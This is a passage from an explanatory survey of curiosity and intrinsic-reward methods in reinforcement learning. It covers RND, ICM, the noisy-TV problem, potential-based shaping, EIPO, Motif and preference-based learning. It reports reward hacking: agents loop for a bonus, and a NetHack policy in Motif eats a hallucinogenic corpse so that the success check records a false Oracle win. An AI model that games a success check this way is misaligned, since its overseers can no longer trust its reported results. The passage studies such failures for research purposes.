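| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first known method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Learners that received only the bonus, not the game's score, still found more than half of the rooms.

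The bonus helped much less with long-range plans. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the points for opening easier doors earlier. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the learner found the strategy only rarely, by accident. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it also tended to jump back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the learner's experience, which would keep the bonus for them high.

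In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained learners in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with forward-model error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games staying alive is enough to score well, and the signal would have revealed part of the task.

The curious learners outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, as in ICM, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the patterns of remaining bricks become more varied as play goes on, and losing brings back the familiar full wall. A learner that seeks unpredictable patterns therefore scores points and avoids losing. In a version of *Pong* with a curious learner controlling both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke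 the emulator.

This is impressive for a reward that contains nothing about winning, but the games themselves probably explain part of it. The study suggests that game designers lay out levels so that new sights come with progress. Where they do not, curiosity helps little, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curiosity-driven learner did worse than random play.

Many of these results came from different learning algorithms and training lengths, so it was hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested every bonus with the same algorithm, Rainbow, and 200 million frames of training. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, which usually takes the best action known so far and occasionally takes a random one.

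On *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the bonuses beat the baseline, and pseudo-counts from 2016 did as well as the newer methods, reaching about 5,000 points. But on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy scored clearly higher. On easier games, ICM and RND only matched the baseline, while pseudo-counts did worse on all but one. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) had noted that a count bonus may hurt performance on easy games by distorting the reward.

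Taïga and colleagues tested RND without the other techniques in its original paper and with a tenth of the training, so their results may understate what RND can do at its best. Yet the table above shows a similar pattern, with large gains on three games and little or none on the rest. A bonus helps when the learner would otherwise find no reward, but elsewhere it mostly diverts the learner's effort from the score.

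### The noisy television

If an outcome is truly random, its prediction error never goes away, so a learner rewarded for prediction errors could sit forever in front of a television that shows static. Burda and colleagues tested this in their large-scale study, using a virtual maze of nine rooms with an external reward of 1 at the end. No learner found the goal without a curiosity reward, but learners with one typically came to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some learners reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

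ICM's features ignore leaves moving in the breeze, but they gave no protection here. The inverse model must detect that the picture changed to infer whether the learner pressed the remote control, so the features retain information about the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes ICM as vulnerable to televisions that respond to the learner's actions.

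The same thing can happen without an added television. In the RND experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game sometimes repeated the learner's previous action at random, a standard precaution against memorised routes. One learner, whose bonus was its forward model's prediction error, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so crossing kept earning it a bonus. As a result, it scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for a learner with no bonus.

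RND avoids this problem because it doesn't predict what comes next. A screen that kept showing pictures it had not shown before might still keep an RND agent watching, because each one would be unfamiliar to the predictor.

### Paying for learning instead of surprise

Schmidhuber's 1991 system, with its reward for changes in the predictor's reliability, was an early answer to this problem, because an error that never shrinks earns nothing. As Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, put it, curiosity moved from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write this learning progress as

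learning progress = log p_after(outcome) − log p_before(outcome)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the model gives to the same outcome after and before learning from it. Information gain is a close relative that looks at beliefs about how the world works instead of predictions:

information gain = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

A coin example shows how the two differ from surprise. Suppose the learner holds a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and flips it. Before the first flip it gives heads a probability of 0.75. Tails would prove that the coin is fair, while heads would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards come out in bits:

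| Event | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip gives tails | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First flip gives heads | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Any flip after the learner knows the coin is fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A surprise reward would keep the learner flipping a fair coin forever. The other two stop paying once there is nothing left to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues prove the general relation for a learner with ideal Bayesian predictions:

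average surprise = information gain + entropy of the noise

The expected surprise from the first flip is 0.81 bits. Information gain accounts for 0.31 bits of this. The other 0.5 bits are noise, because there is a 50% chance that the coin is fair, and a fair coin's flip has one bit of randomness.

Learning progress may solve the problem, but most researchers kept using prediction error, mainly because it takes less computation. Measuring progress means updating the model and testing it again at every step, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a feasible way to do this. Information gain is even harder to compute because it requires a probability for every way the world might work.

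Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this computation by using a sequence model that learns from its context without changing its weights. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. But when an experiment's outcome depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts, not on what happened just before, one of their rewards approaches true information gain as the run gets longer.

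Information gain also fades faster than a count bonus. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it never exceeds 1/N̂. At a pseudo-count of 100, information gain is therefore at most 0.01, while the count bonus is 0.1. Earlier theoretical work by Kolter and Ng found that when bonuses shrink this fast, the learner explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. So even a reward that ignores noise can fade before the learner has explored a place enough.

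### Empowerment

Empowerment pays the learner for being somewhere that its actions matter. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that a choice of action A can carry about a later observation S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H stands for entropy, or average uncertainty, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. In a room with four doors to four distinguishable places, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the doors are locked, it falls to zero. It is also zero if the learner has four buttons that each produce pure static, so empowerment gives the learner no reward for watching the noisy television.

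Unlike the other bonuses, empowerment does not fade with familiarity. A remote control that reliably selects one of 16 television channels gives the learner 4 bits of empowerment, even after the learner has watched every channel a thousand times.

### An alarm that nobody checks

The failures described so far involve imperfect models or traps that training might eventually escape. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what happens when the learner maximises its curiosity reward perfectly, using a small environment whose optimal policies can be worked out exactly.

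A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the learner permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, and every second step it shows a digit the learner selects with a button and a colour decided by a fair coin toss. The learner knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes, the learner can observe whether the alarm is ringing on the steps in between.

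Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores strictly better than another if its history can be used to reproduce the other's, but not the reverse. Inspection explores strictly better than play by this definition. A learner that inspected can reproduce everything it would have seen in play mode by copying its alarm observations and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. A learner that played cannot reproduce the answer inspection would have given, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. In the worst case, the learner can only guess, and will be wrong half the time.

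For rewards that depend on beliefs, they give "never rings" a probability of one half, and split the other half so that each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. Using their formulas, we can compare what each mode earns:

| Reward | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus over 10,000 steps | At most 202 | At least 278 with the best use of the buttons |
| Expected surprise over the whole run | 3 bits | 4 bits, plus 1 more at every later display step |
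| Empowerment, long-run average | 0 bits per step | 0.5 bits per step |
| Information gain at startup | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The count bonus favours play because the display keeps showing several labels, while a learner that inspects sees almost nothing but zeros afterwards. Over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy under this bonus skips inspection. Surprise favours play because each coin toss for the colour yields one bit of surprise, however well the learner knows that the coin is fair. This holds at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so a more patient learner still prefers play. Empowerment favours play because the buttons control the digit, whereas after inspection the display is dark and there is nothing to control.

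The result applies to ideal optima, so a real learner might still inspect by luck or through imperfect training. The choice at startup is also permanent, which makes the mistake more serious than in most games, where a player can go back. Still, the result shows that better algorithms and more computing power would not fix these rewards, because here a stronger optimiser would skip the useful inspection more reliably.

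### Which rewards favour better exploration

Viteri and colleagues also prove positive results for two rewards, information gain and the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the learner's probabilities for each possible world. In the alarm example, both rewards favour inspection for any fixed number of steps and any discount factor below 1.

Their general theorem concerns the total of these rewards over unlimited time, without discounting. It assumes that the possible worlds, actions and observations are finite in number, and that the starting beliefs give every world a nonzero probability. Any strict improvement in exploration then earns a higher total. If some policy explores completely, the optimal policies are exactly those that explore completely. The guarantee extends to some infinite sets of worlds under further mathematical conditions.

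The alarm example falls outside those conditions because the alarm's delay has no upper limit. Over unlimited time, every policy in the example earns the same 2 bits of information gain. A learner that skipped inspection grows more confident the longer the alarm stays silent, and its average uncertainty approaches zero, even though the alarm could still sound later.

Other ways of paying for changes in belief can fail even with few worlds. Suppose the learner can discover four unknown bits all at once, or only three of them, one at a time. With 16 equally likely worlds, the rewards are:

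| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

The last rule gives more reward for less learning because it adds up every change in belief along the way, and three small changes total more than one large one.

Rewarding learning progress doesn't guarantee useful learning either. Viteri and colleagues studied compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of learning progress, which rewards a learner when an updated compressor can describe the learner's past observations in fewer bits. In their example, one button shows an unknown fact about the world and another shows the result of a single coin toss. After the first press, the machine repeats the same value forever. The two possible histories are equally compressible on average. For any compressor fixed in advance,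 the buttons can be wired so that pressing the coin-toss button is an optimal policy. Someone who already knows which button matters might be able to change this by telling the compressor.

They also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can compute it in general. The rewards with the best guarantees are therefore the hardest to use, and designers of practical systems have mostly settled for ones that take less computation.

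### Twenty-four objectives compared

How much do these theoretical failures matter in practice? Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran a broad comparison. They tested 24 self-generated rewards by how well each helped a learner build a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to. They sorted the rewards into three families:

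- **Curiosity**, in their narrower sense, covers prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress.
- **Entropy** rewards visits to rarely seen states.
- **Competency** covers empowerment and related methods that reward distinguishable outcomes.

Each learner first explored with only its self-generated reward. A separate policy then practised a task inside the finished world model. This stage used the task's own reward, which did not influence the exploration or the model. In some experiments, the researchers then let the learner practise the task in the real environment and measured how quickly it improved.

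The curiosity family did best overall, though no reward was best everywhere. In 25 simulated movement tasks, many rewards produced policies as good as those trained directly on the task. In Craftax, a harder environment where players gather resources and craft tools, the best reward reached 51% of the performance of direct training. Many entropy and competency methods that had beaten random exploration in the movement tasks were of no use in Craftax. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods struggle with images because they depend on estimates of mutual information, which are hard to make from so much data.

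Adding components to a curiosity reward often did not improve results. Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the world model's own features improved results by 17.7% on average, compared with 12.8% for ICM and 20.1% for RND. Never Give Up, which adds a memory of recent states to RND, reached 23.8%. Proto-RL, an entropy method, reached 25.8%, so the ranking of families is a poor guide to choosing a particular reward.

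Plain prediction error does well here despite failing on the alarm. These environments probably contain few sources of endless, uninformative variety and few choices that can't be undone. The comparison shows which rewards work in environments like these, but a learner on the open internet would meet far more noise.

In Craftax, a learner that had first explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice on the task, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. The second learner would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the first had already explored for 5 million steps, so it used more experience in total. It needed less practice with the task's reward, which is an advantage only where that reward is harder to obtain than exploration experience.

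## When does adding an internal reward change what the learner ends up doing?

The Craftax learner explored with its curiosity bonus first and practised the task afterwards, so it never had to trade exploration against task performance. Most systems train on a weighted sum of the curiosity bonus and the task reward, and the best policy for that sum can be a bad policy for the task.

### A loop that beats the goal

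Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 stands in room A. One step to the right is the goal, which pays 1 and ends the episode. One step to the left is room B, and a designer who wants the learner to look around has attached a bonus of 0.1 to entering it. Nothing stops the learner from walking back to A and entering B again. If it does this forever, it collects 0.1 on every second step:

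0.1 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 1.03

Looping forever is worth more here than taking the goal, either immediately or after looping for a while, so the optimal policy never finishes the task. The problem gets worse as the learner gives more weight to future reward. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only 0.53 and the learner takes the goal, but at 0.99 the loop is worth about 5.

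Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two examples from robotics. A learner that is meant to ride a bicycle to a distant point, and earns extra reward for balancing, may ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. A robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball may collect so much reward from touching it that scoring no longer matters. Designers can try to fix both problems by adjusting the size of the bonus, but the right size is hard to find.

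### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one family of bonuses is safe at any size. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the learner for changes in potential:

bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this bonus does not change which policies are optimal. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that the original proof covers tasks that run forever or end in one fixed final state.

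To prove it, follow the learner from its starting state s₀ for T steps and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first and last appears twice, with the same power of γ but opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. The bonus therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

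In the two-room example, let Φ(A) and the goal's potential be 0 and let Φ(B) be 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The learner still receives 0.1 for entering B, but it now receives about −0.105 for leaving. Leaving happens one step later, so that penalty is discounted to exactly −0.1. The discounted rewards from each lap sum to zero, so the learner takes the goal.

If an episode can end in different states, γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes, and the learner gains by ending in a state with high potential. Forbes and colleagues describe a known fix, which sets the potential to zero at the last step, whatever state the learner is in.

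*Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a result similar to this theorem in 1975. The slides from Brown University also state a converse, that any bonus without the potential form causes trouble in some environment. A bonus with the potential form is therefore the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about the environment in advance.

A bonus that adds up to the same total whatever the learner does can still give the learner a first guess about which states are good, which experience gradually corrects. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows this for learners that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. A learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential of each state, Φ(s), added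 to its Q-values for that state. The two also behave identically under nearly all common ways of choosing actions.

The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but it doesn't limit how long the learner takes to find it, and a bad guess at the initial values can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the learner must reach a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, that time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments.

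### Why curiosity bonuses do not cancel

A potential-based reward must subtract as much when the learner leaves a state as it added when the learner arrived. Most curiosity bonuses, including counts and prediction errors, don't meet this condition because they are never negative. A trip through unfamiliar states therefore earns a positive total that depends on the route. Most of these bonuses also fade as states become familiar, which no fixed function of the state left and the state entered can reproduce.

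A bonus does less damage if it fades, because once it reaches zero everywhere, only the task reward remains. But noise can keep a prediction-error bonus high indefinitely, an empowerment bonus does not fade at all, and some designers reset the visit counts at the start of each episode, so every state counts as new again. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one, and notes that designers can shrink the bonus's weight over time.

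Shrinking the bonus's weight to zero restores the original task, because the last part of training uses the task reward alone. But the learner may still need the bonus at that point. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus whose weight reached zero halfway through training. The learner did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered.

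### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues had proposed a different fix in 2024, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The learner receives its curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all the bonuses it has given. To account for discounting, it subtracts F/γᵏ for a bonus F given k steps before the end. The discounted total of intrinsic reward is therefore zero however the learner behaved. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the learner has yet to take. ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment does not.

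The deduction is deliberately delayed so that the learner pursues the bonus for a while, which helps it explore, before it learns that the bonus has no net value. A learner that accounted for the deduction from the start would ignore the bonus and lose that help.

A large deduction at the end can also wrongly teach the learner that whatever it was doing late in the episode was bad. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction averages zero.

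They tested this in DoorKey, a small grid where the learner must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a position within the current episode.

| Reward | Weak bonus (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99): training steps to converge, final episode length | Strong bonus (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995): the same |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67 million, 36.4 | 1.26 million, 51.2 |
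| Plain bonus | 1.46 million, 37.3 | 6.07 million, 62.0 |
| PBIM without normalisation | 2.29 million, 37.1 | Never, 634.7 |
| No bonus | 2.95 million, 35.9 | Never, 634.8 |

With the strong bonus, normalised PBIM learned almost five times as fast as the plain bonus and found shorter routes. With the weak bonus, the plain version learned fastest, but the learner without a bonus ended with the shortest routes. In a second test, a walk along a cliff edge, a learner with a plain RND bonus kept exploring and never reached the goal. A learner with normalised PBIM collected as much reward as one without a bonus.

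The method then failed on a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a learner using PBIM never scored a point in the 2025 experiments. There was only one run of each version, but the size of PBIM's deductions adequately explains the failure. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 999 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000, which far outweighs everything else the learner could learn from.

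*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extended the idea by letting the program deduct each bonus after a chosen delay rather than at the end. Short delays avoid the explosion, and the best delay on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a single step. Even with that delay, the learner scored lower than one using plain RND, because a bonus that is deducted almost immediately gives the learner little incentive to explore.

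Forbes and colleagues replaced these schemes with one that corrects the bonus only where it would change a decision. The learner estimates its future task reward and its future bonus separately. If an action looks worse for the task than following the current policy, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse on task reward and bonus combined. If the action looks at least as good for the task, the method raises the bonus where necessary. These bonuses need not have the potential form, which is consistent with the converse above because the method relies on estimates for one particular environment.

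Those estimates are poor early in training, so the most successful version introduced the correction gradually. It beat plain RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* by a statistically significant margin. The proof that it preserves the optimal policy assumes accurate estimates, so in practice the guarantee is only as reliable as the learner's estimates of each action's value.

### Making the task reward a constraint

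Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the bonus alone and adjust its importance during training. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from a constrained problem:

maximise task return + bonus return, subject to task return = the best task return possible

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO approximates it with a second policy that trains on the task reward alone. The main policy trains on

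(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and α changes with the gap between the two policies:

α ← α − step size × (task return of the main policy − task return of the task-only policy)

If curiosity is lowering the main policy's task score, α rises and the task reward counts for more, while α falls and the bonus counts for more if the main policy is scoring higher than the policy it is compared with.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured markers appeared in new places every episode and so kept the RND bonus high. The markers distracted a learner with a plain RND bonus, and it did worse than a learner with no bonus. A learner trained with EIPO did better than both. It favoured exploration for roughly the first half-million steps, and after about a million it shifted towards the goal it had found.

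They then tested the methods on 61 Atari games and estimated how likely a run with one method was to outscore a run with another. Plain RND beat training on the task reward alone with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus gave no overall benefit. EIPO beat task-only training with a probability of 0.65 and beat a gradually shrinking bonus with a probability of 0.59. A fixed schedule seems to suit some games and not others. In *Carnival*, for example, α fell late in training and the score jumped, so the learner apparently needed more exploration at the end. On the games where RND already helped, EIPO did about as well as RND.

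There is no proof that EIPO's final policy is optimal for the task, and EIPO's gains were less consistent when ICM supplied the bonus. It still improved results across many games, while the methods with the strongest guarantees had trouble on one hard game.

Experiments on simulated robots show a similar gap between guarantee and performance. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compared methods on 29 tasks with helper rewards that engineers wrote by hand. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, though the test put shaping at some disadvantage because it used the engineers' rewards as potentials, which they were not designed to be. EIPO did better than the task reward alone but no better than a policy trained only on the helper rewards.

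Their own method, HEPO, keeps EIPO's constraint but changes the policy used for comparison. The main policy must do at least as well on the task as a policy trained on the helper rewards, which is a harder standard when a policy learns very little from the task reward alone. The main policy beat the one trained on the helper rewards with a probability of 62%.

In another test, twelve graduate students wrote helper rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of them got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO reached 94% of the performance that standard training achieves with the engineers' reward. With the same student rewards, standard training reached 44% and potential-based shaping reached 0%.

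A more recent design leaves the bonus out of the main policy's objective, which is task reward alone. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026), several exploratory policies each train on a different self-generated reward. The method then computes the gradient of task reward for each exploratory policy and uses these gradients to update the main policy.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

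These repairs all assume that the designer's goal is the right thing to train on and that the bonus may distort it. This is correct for a learner that can find the optimal policy, but real learners have limited memory, experience and ability to plan.

A learner that looks only one step ahead is in a long corridor, three steps from a goal with a reward of 1. The task reward is zero for a step in either direction, so the learner has no reason to prefer one. If we add an internal reward based on a potential equal to the best return available from each position, with γ = 0.95, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns about −0.09. The learner can then choose the right direction by looking one step ahead. The optimal policy is unchanged, but this learner could not have found it from the task reward alone. However, a designer would need to have solved the task already to write down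 that potential.

Singh and colleagues turned this into a general problem, the optimal reward problem. Let the designer have a score for the learner's whole life, and let the learner train on some internal reward r. The task is to find

r* = the r that gives the highest average score when this learner trains on r

The average is taken over the environments the learner might face. A perfect planner with full knowledge can't do better with any other reward than with the designer's score itself. A limited learner often can, and the reward that helps it doesn't have to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

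In one experiment, a simulated animal lived in a grid with two boxes that could contain food, and its score counted only the food it ate. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the animal's life, so a reward for eating gave it nothing to learn from until then. When the researchers searched through many possible reward functions, the best ones also rewarded opening boxes. Animals with such a reward practised on empty boxes, which an observer would probably have called play, and were ready when the food arrived.

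This search is expensive because each candidate reward needs a fresh learner and a whole lifetime. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh replaced it with gradients. A network with weights η produces the internal reward, and the policy has weights θ. Training alternates between two updates:

1. θ′ = θ + a × gradient, with respect to θ, of (task return + internal return)
2. η′ = η + b × gradient, with respect to η, of the task return under θ′

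Here a and b are step sizes. The second update works because θ′ depends on the internal reward. If a slightly larger reward for opening doors would have produced a policy that scored higher on the task, the update changes η to increase that reward. Lee and colleagues class such methods as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation is nested inside another.

Neither the search nor the gradient can distinguish a good internal reward from a bad one without the designer's score. The learner can train mostly on its own signals, but something outside it has to select them.

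### An AI-written reward that beat the score

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead obtained an internal reward by asking a language model. It tested this reward in *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "The door opens."

1. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, saw pairs of these messages from recorded games and chose the more promising one, or neither.
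2. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. They discarded scores in the lower half of the range and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode.
4. A separate policy then trained on this reward with PPO, either alone or together with the game's reward.

Klissarov and colleagues call the result intrinsic motivation, but under the definitions used here it is mostly externally supplied, because a separate, fixed model determines which messages are good. Only the division by the message count depends on the learner's own history. Without that division, the learner fell into endless loops, seeking out armour and weapons that its controls did not let it use.

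A policy trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained policy rushed down into the dungeon, where each new level brings points and more dangerous monsters. The Motif policy stayed alive longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Because the score gives points for killing the pet, the score-trained policy killed its pet in 99% of games, compared with 33% for the Motif policy.

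Klissarov and colleagues think the reward worked so well because it rewarded early steps toward later points. Llama 2 had learned from its training text that opened doors and staircases tend to lead to progress, so the policy received reward long before it scored points. In this respect the reward resembles the potential in the corridor.

Combining the two rewards raised the score, which was the designer's goal, even further. But when the weight on the score increased beyond a certain point, the policy's score fell until it was no better than that of a policy trained on the score alone.

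### Hallucinating the Oracle

The hardest task in the set was finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The task reward was 50 for standing near the Oracle and zero otherwise. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. A policy trained with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

The researchers watched the policy play and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the policy next approached a monster and did not attack it, even when the monster attacked first. If the policy lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checks for success recorded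 a win.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own produce misaligned behaviour when a learner optimises them together. Policies trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes learners that seek out in-game hallucinations among its 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers.

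The outcome also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When the researchers rephrased them without changing their meaning much and trained again with both rewards, the policy went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Someone comparing the two prompts would have had little chance of predicting which one led to the drug.

None of the guarantees described earlier would have ruled out the trick. The success check accepted a hallucinated Oracle, so eating the mold was already a good policy under the task reward, and a potential-based bonus would not have changed that. The trick would also have satisfied EIPO's constraint, since it earns task reward. The fault lay in the external reward, and Motif made the policy competent enough to exploit it. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that a win counted only if the player was not hallucinating, the policy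 trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often.

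## What can curiosity add to human feedback?

People giving feedback to a learning system can only compare behaviour it has produced. If a simulated robot has never stood up, nobody can say which way of standing they prefer, and if a language model never writes a certain kind of answer, people can't encourage it through ratings. A curiosity reward can change which behaviours the system produces for people to judge. Unlike reading the score in a video game, each comparison takes somebody's time. Curiosity is therefore useful if it reduces the number of comparisons needed, or if it leads to good behaviour that people would otherwise never have seen.

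### Exploring before asking

An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and a person watching two clips of it twitching has little reason to prefer either. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot explore before anyone judges it:

1. The robot trains on a curiosity reward alone. Each state s earns log ‖s − s_k‖, where s_k is the k-th most similar state among all those visited so far. States unlike anything earlier earn the most.
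2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns from the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The policy trains on the reward model. Whenever the reward model changes, the program rescores all the robot's past experience, so that old experience stays useful.

Steps 2 and 3 then repeat. On three simulated running and walking tasks, the teacher was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The robot had no access to that reward. With 1,400 comparisons, it did as well as a robot trained directly on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. An earlier preference method did worse than the version of it trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

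Exploration accounts for only part of this saving. On the four-legged walking task, rescoring old experience brought a large improvement by itself, and exploring first added to it. Exploring first also helped the earlier method on two of the three tasks.

Lee and colleagues then acted as the teachers themselves. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200, never spending more than an hour on a task. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward had reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to use both. A reward for variety could not have corrected this, because walking on one leg is as good a source of new states as walking on two.

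### Curiosity about what people want

Variety becomes a crude guide once the comparisons have started, since there are a great many new ways to fall over and a teacher needs to see only a few of them. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a bonus called RUNE. They fitted three reward models to the same comparisons, starting from different random weights, and paid the robot for going where the three disagree:

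total reward = mean of the three scores + β × their standard deviation

Suppose the three models score a movement at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. At the starting value of β = 0.05, the bonus is about 0.012. If all three models give 0.5, there is no bonus. The weight β shrinks as training goes on.

The prediction error in ICM measures how little the learner knows about its surroundings, while disagreement between reward models measures how little it knows about what the teacher wants. Rewarding a robot for this disagreement leads it to collect experience that will be informative for the teacher to compare next.

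Liang and colleagues tested this on robot-arm tasks. They added RUNE to PEBBLE in the first six rows below and to a different preference method in the last row.

| Task | Full number of comparisons | Success without RUNE, full number | Success with RUNE, half the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
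| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Press a button | 20,000 | 46% | 51% |

With half the comparisons, the robot with RUNE did at least as well on every task. Each figure averages only five runs, and on some tasks the runs differed so much that a single row is weak evidence, but all seven rows show the same pattern. ICM and a bonus for variety also sped up learning, though less than RUNE did.

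The teacher was again a program. Human teachers get tired and contradict themselves, so some of the disagreement between reward models would come from their inconsistent answers. The robot might then be drawn to behaviour that people can't agree on, much as a learner that seeks surprise is drawn to a noisy television.

### Answers that never come up

Most RLHF for language models leaves it to chance which answers raters see. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gathers new preference pairs during training.

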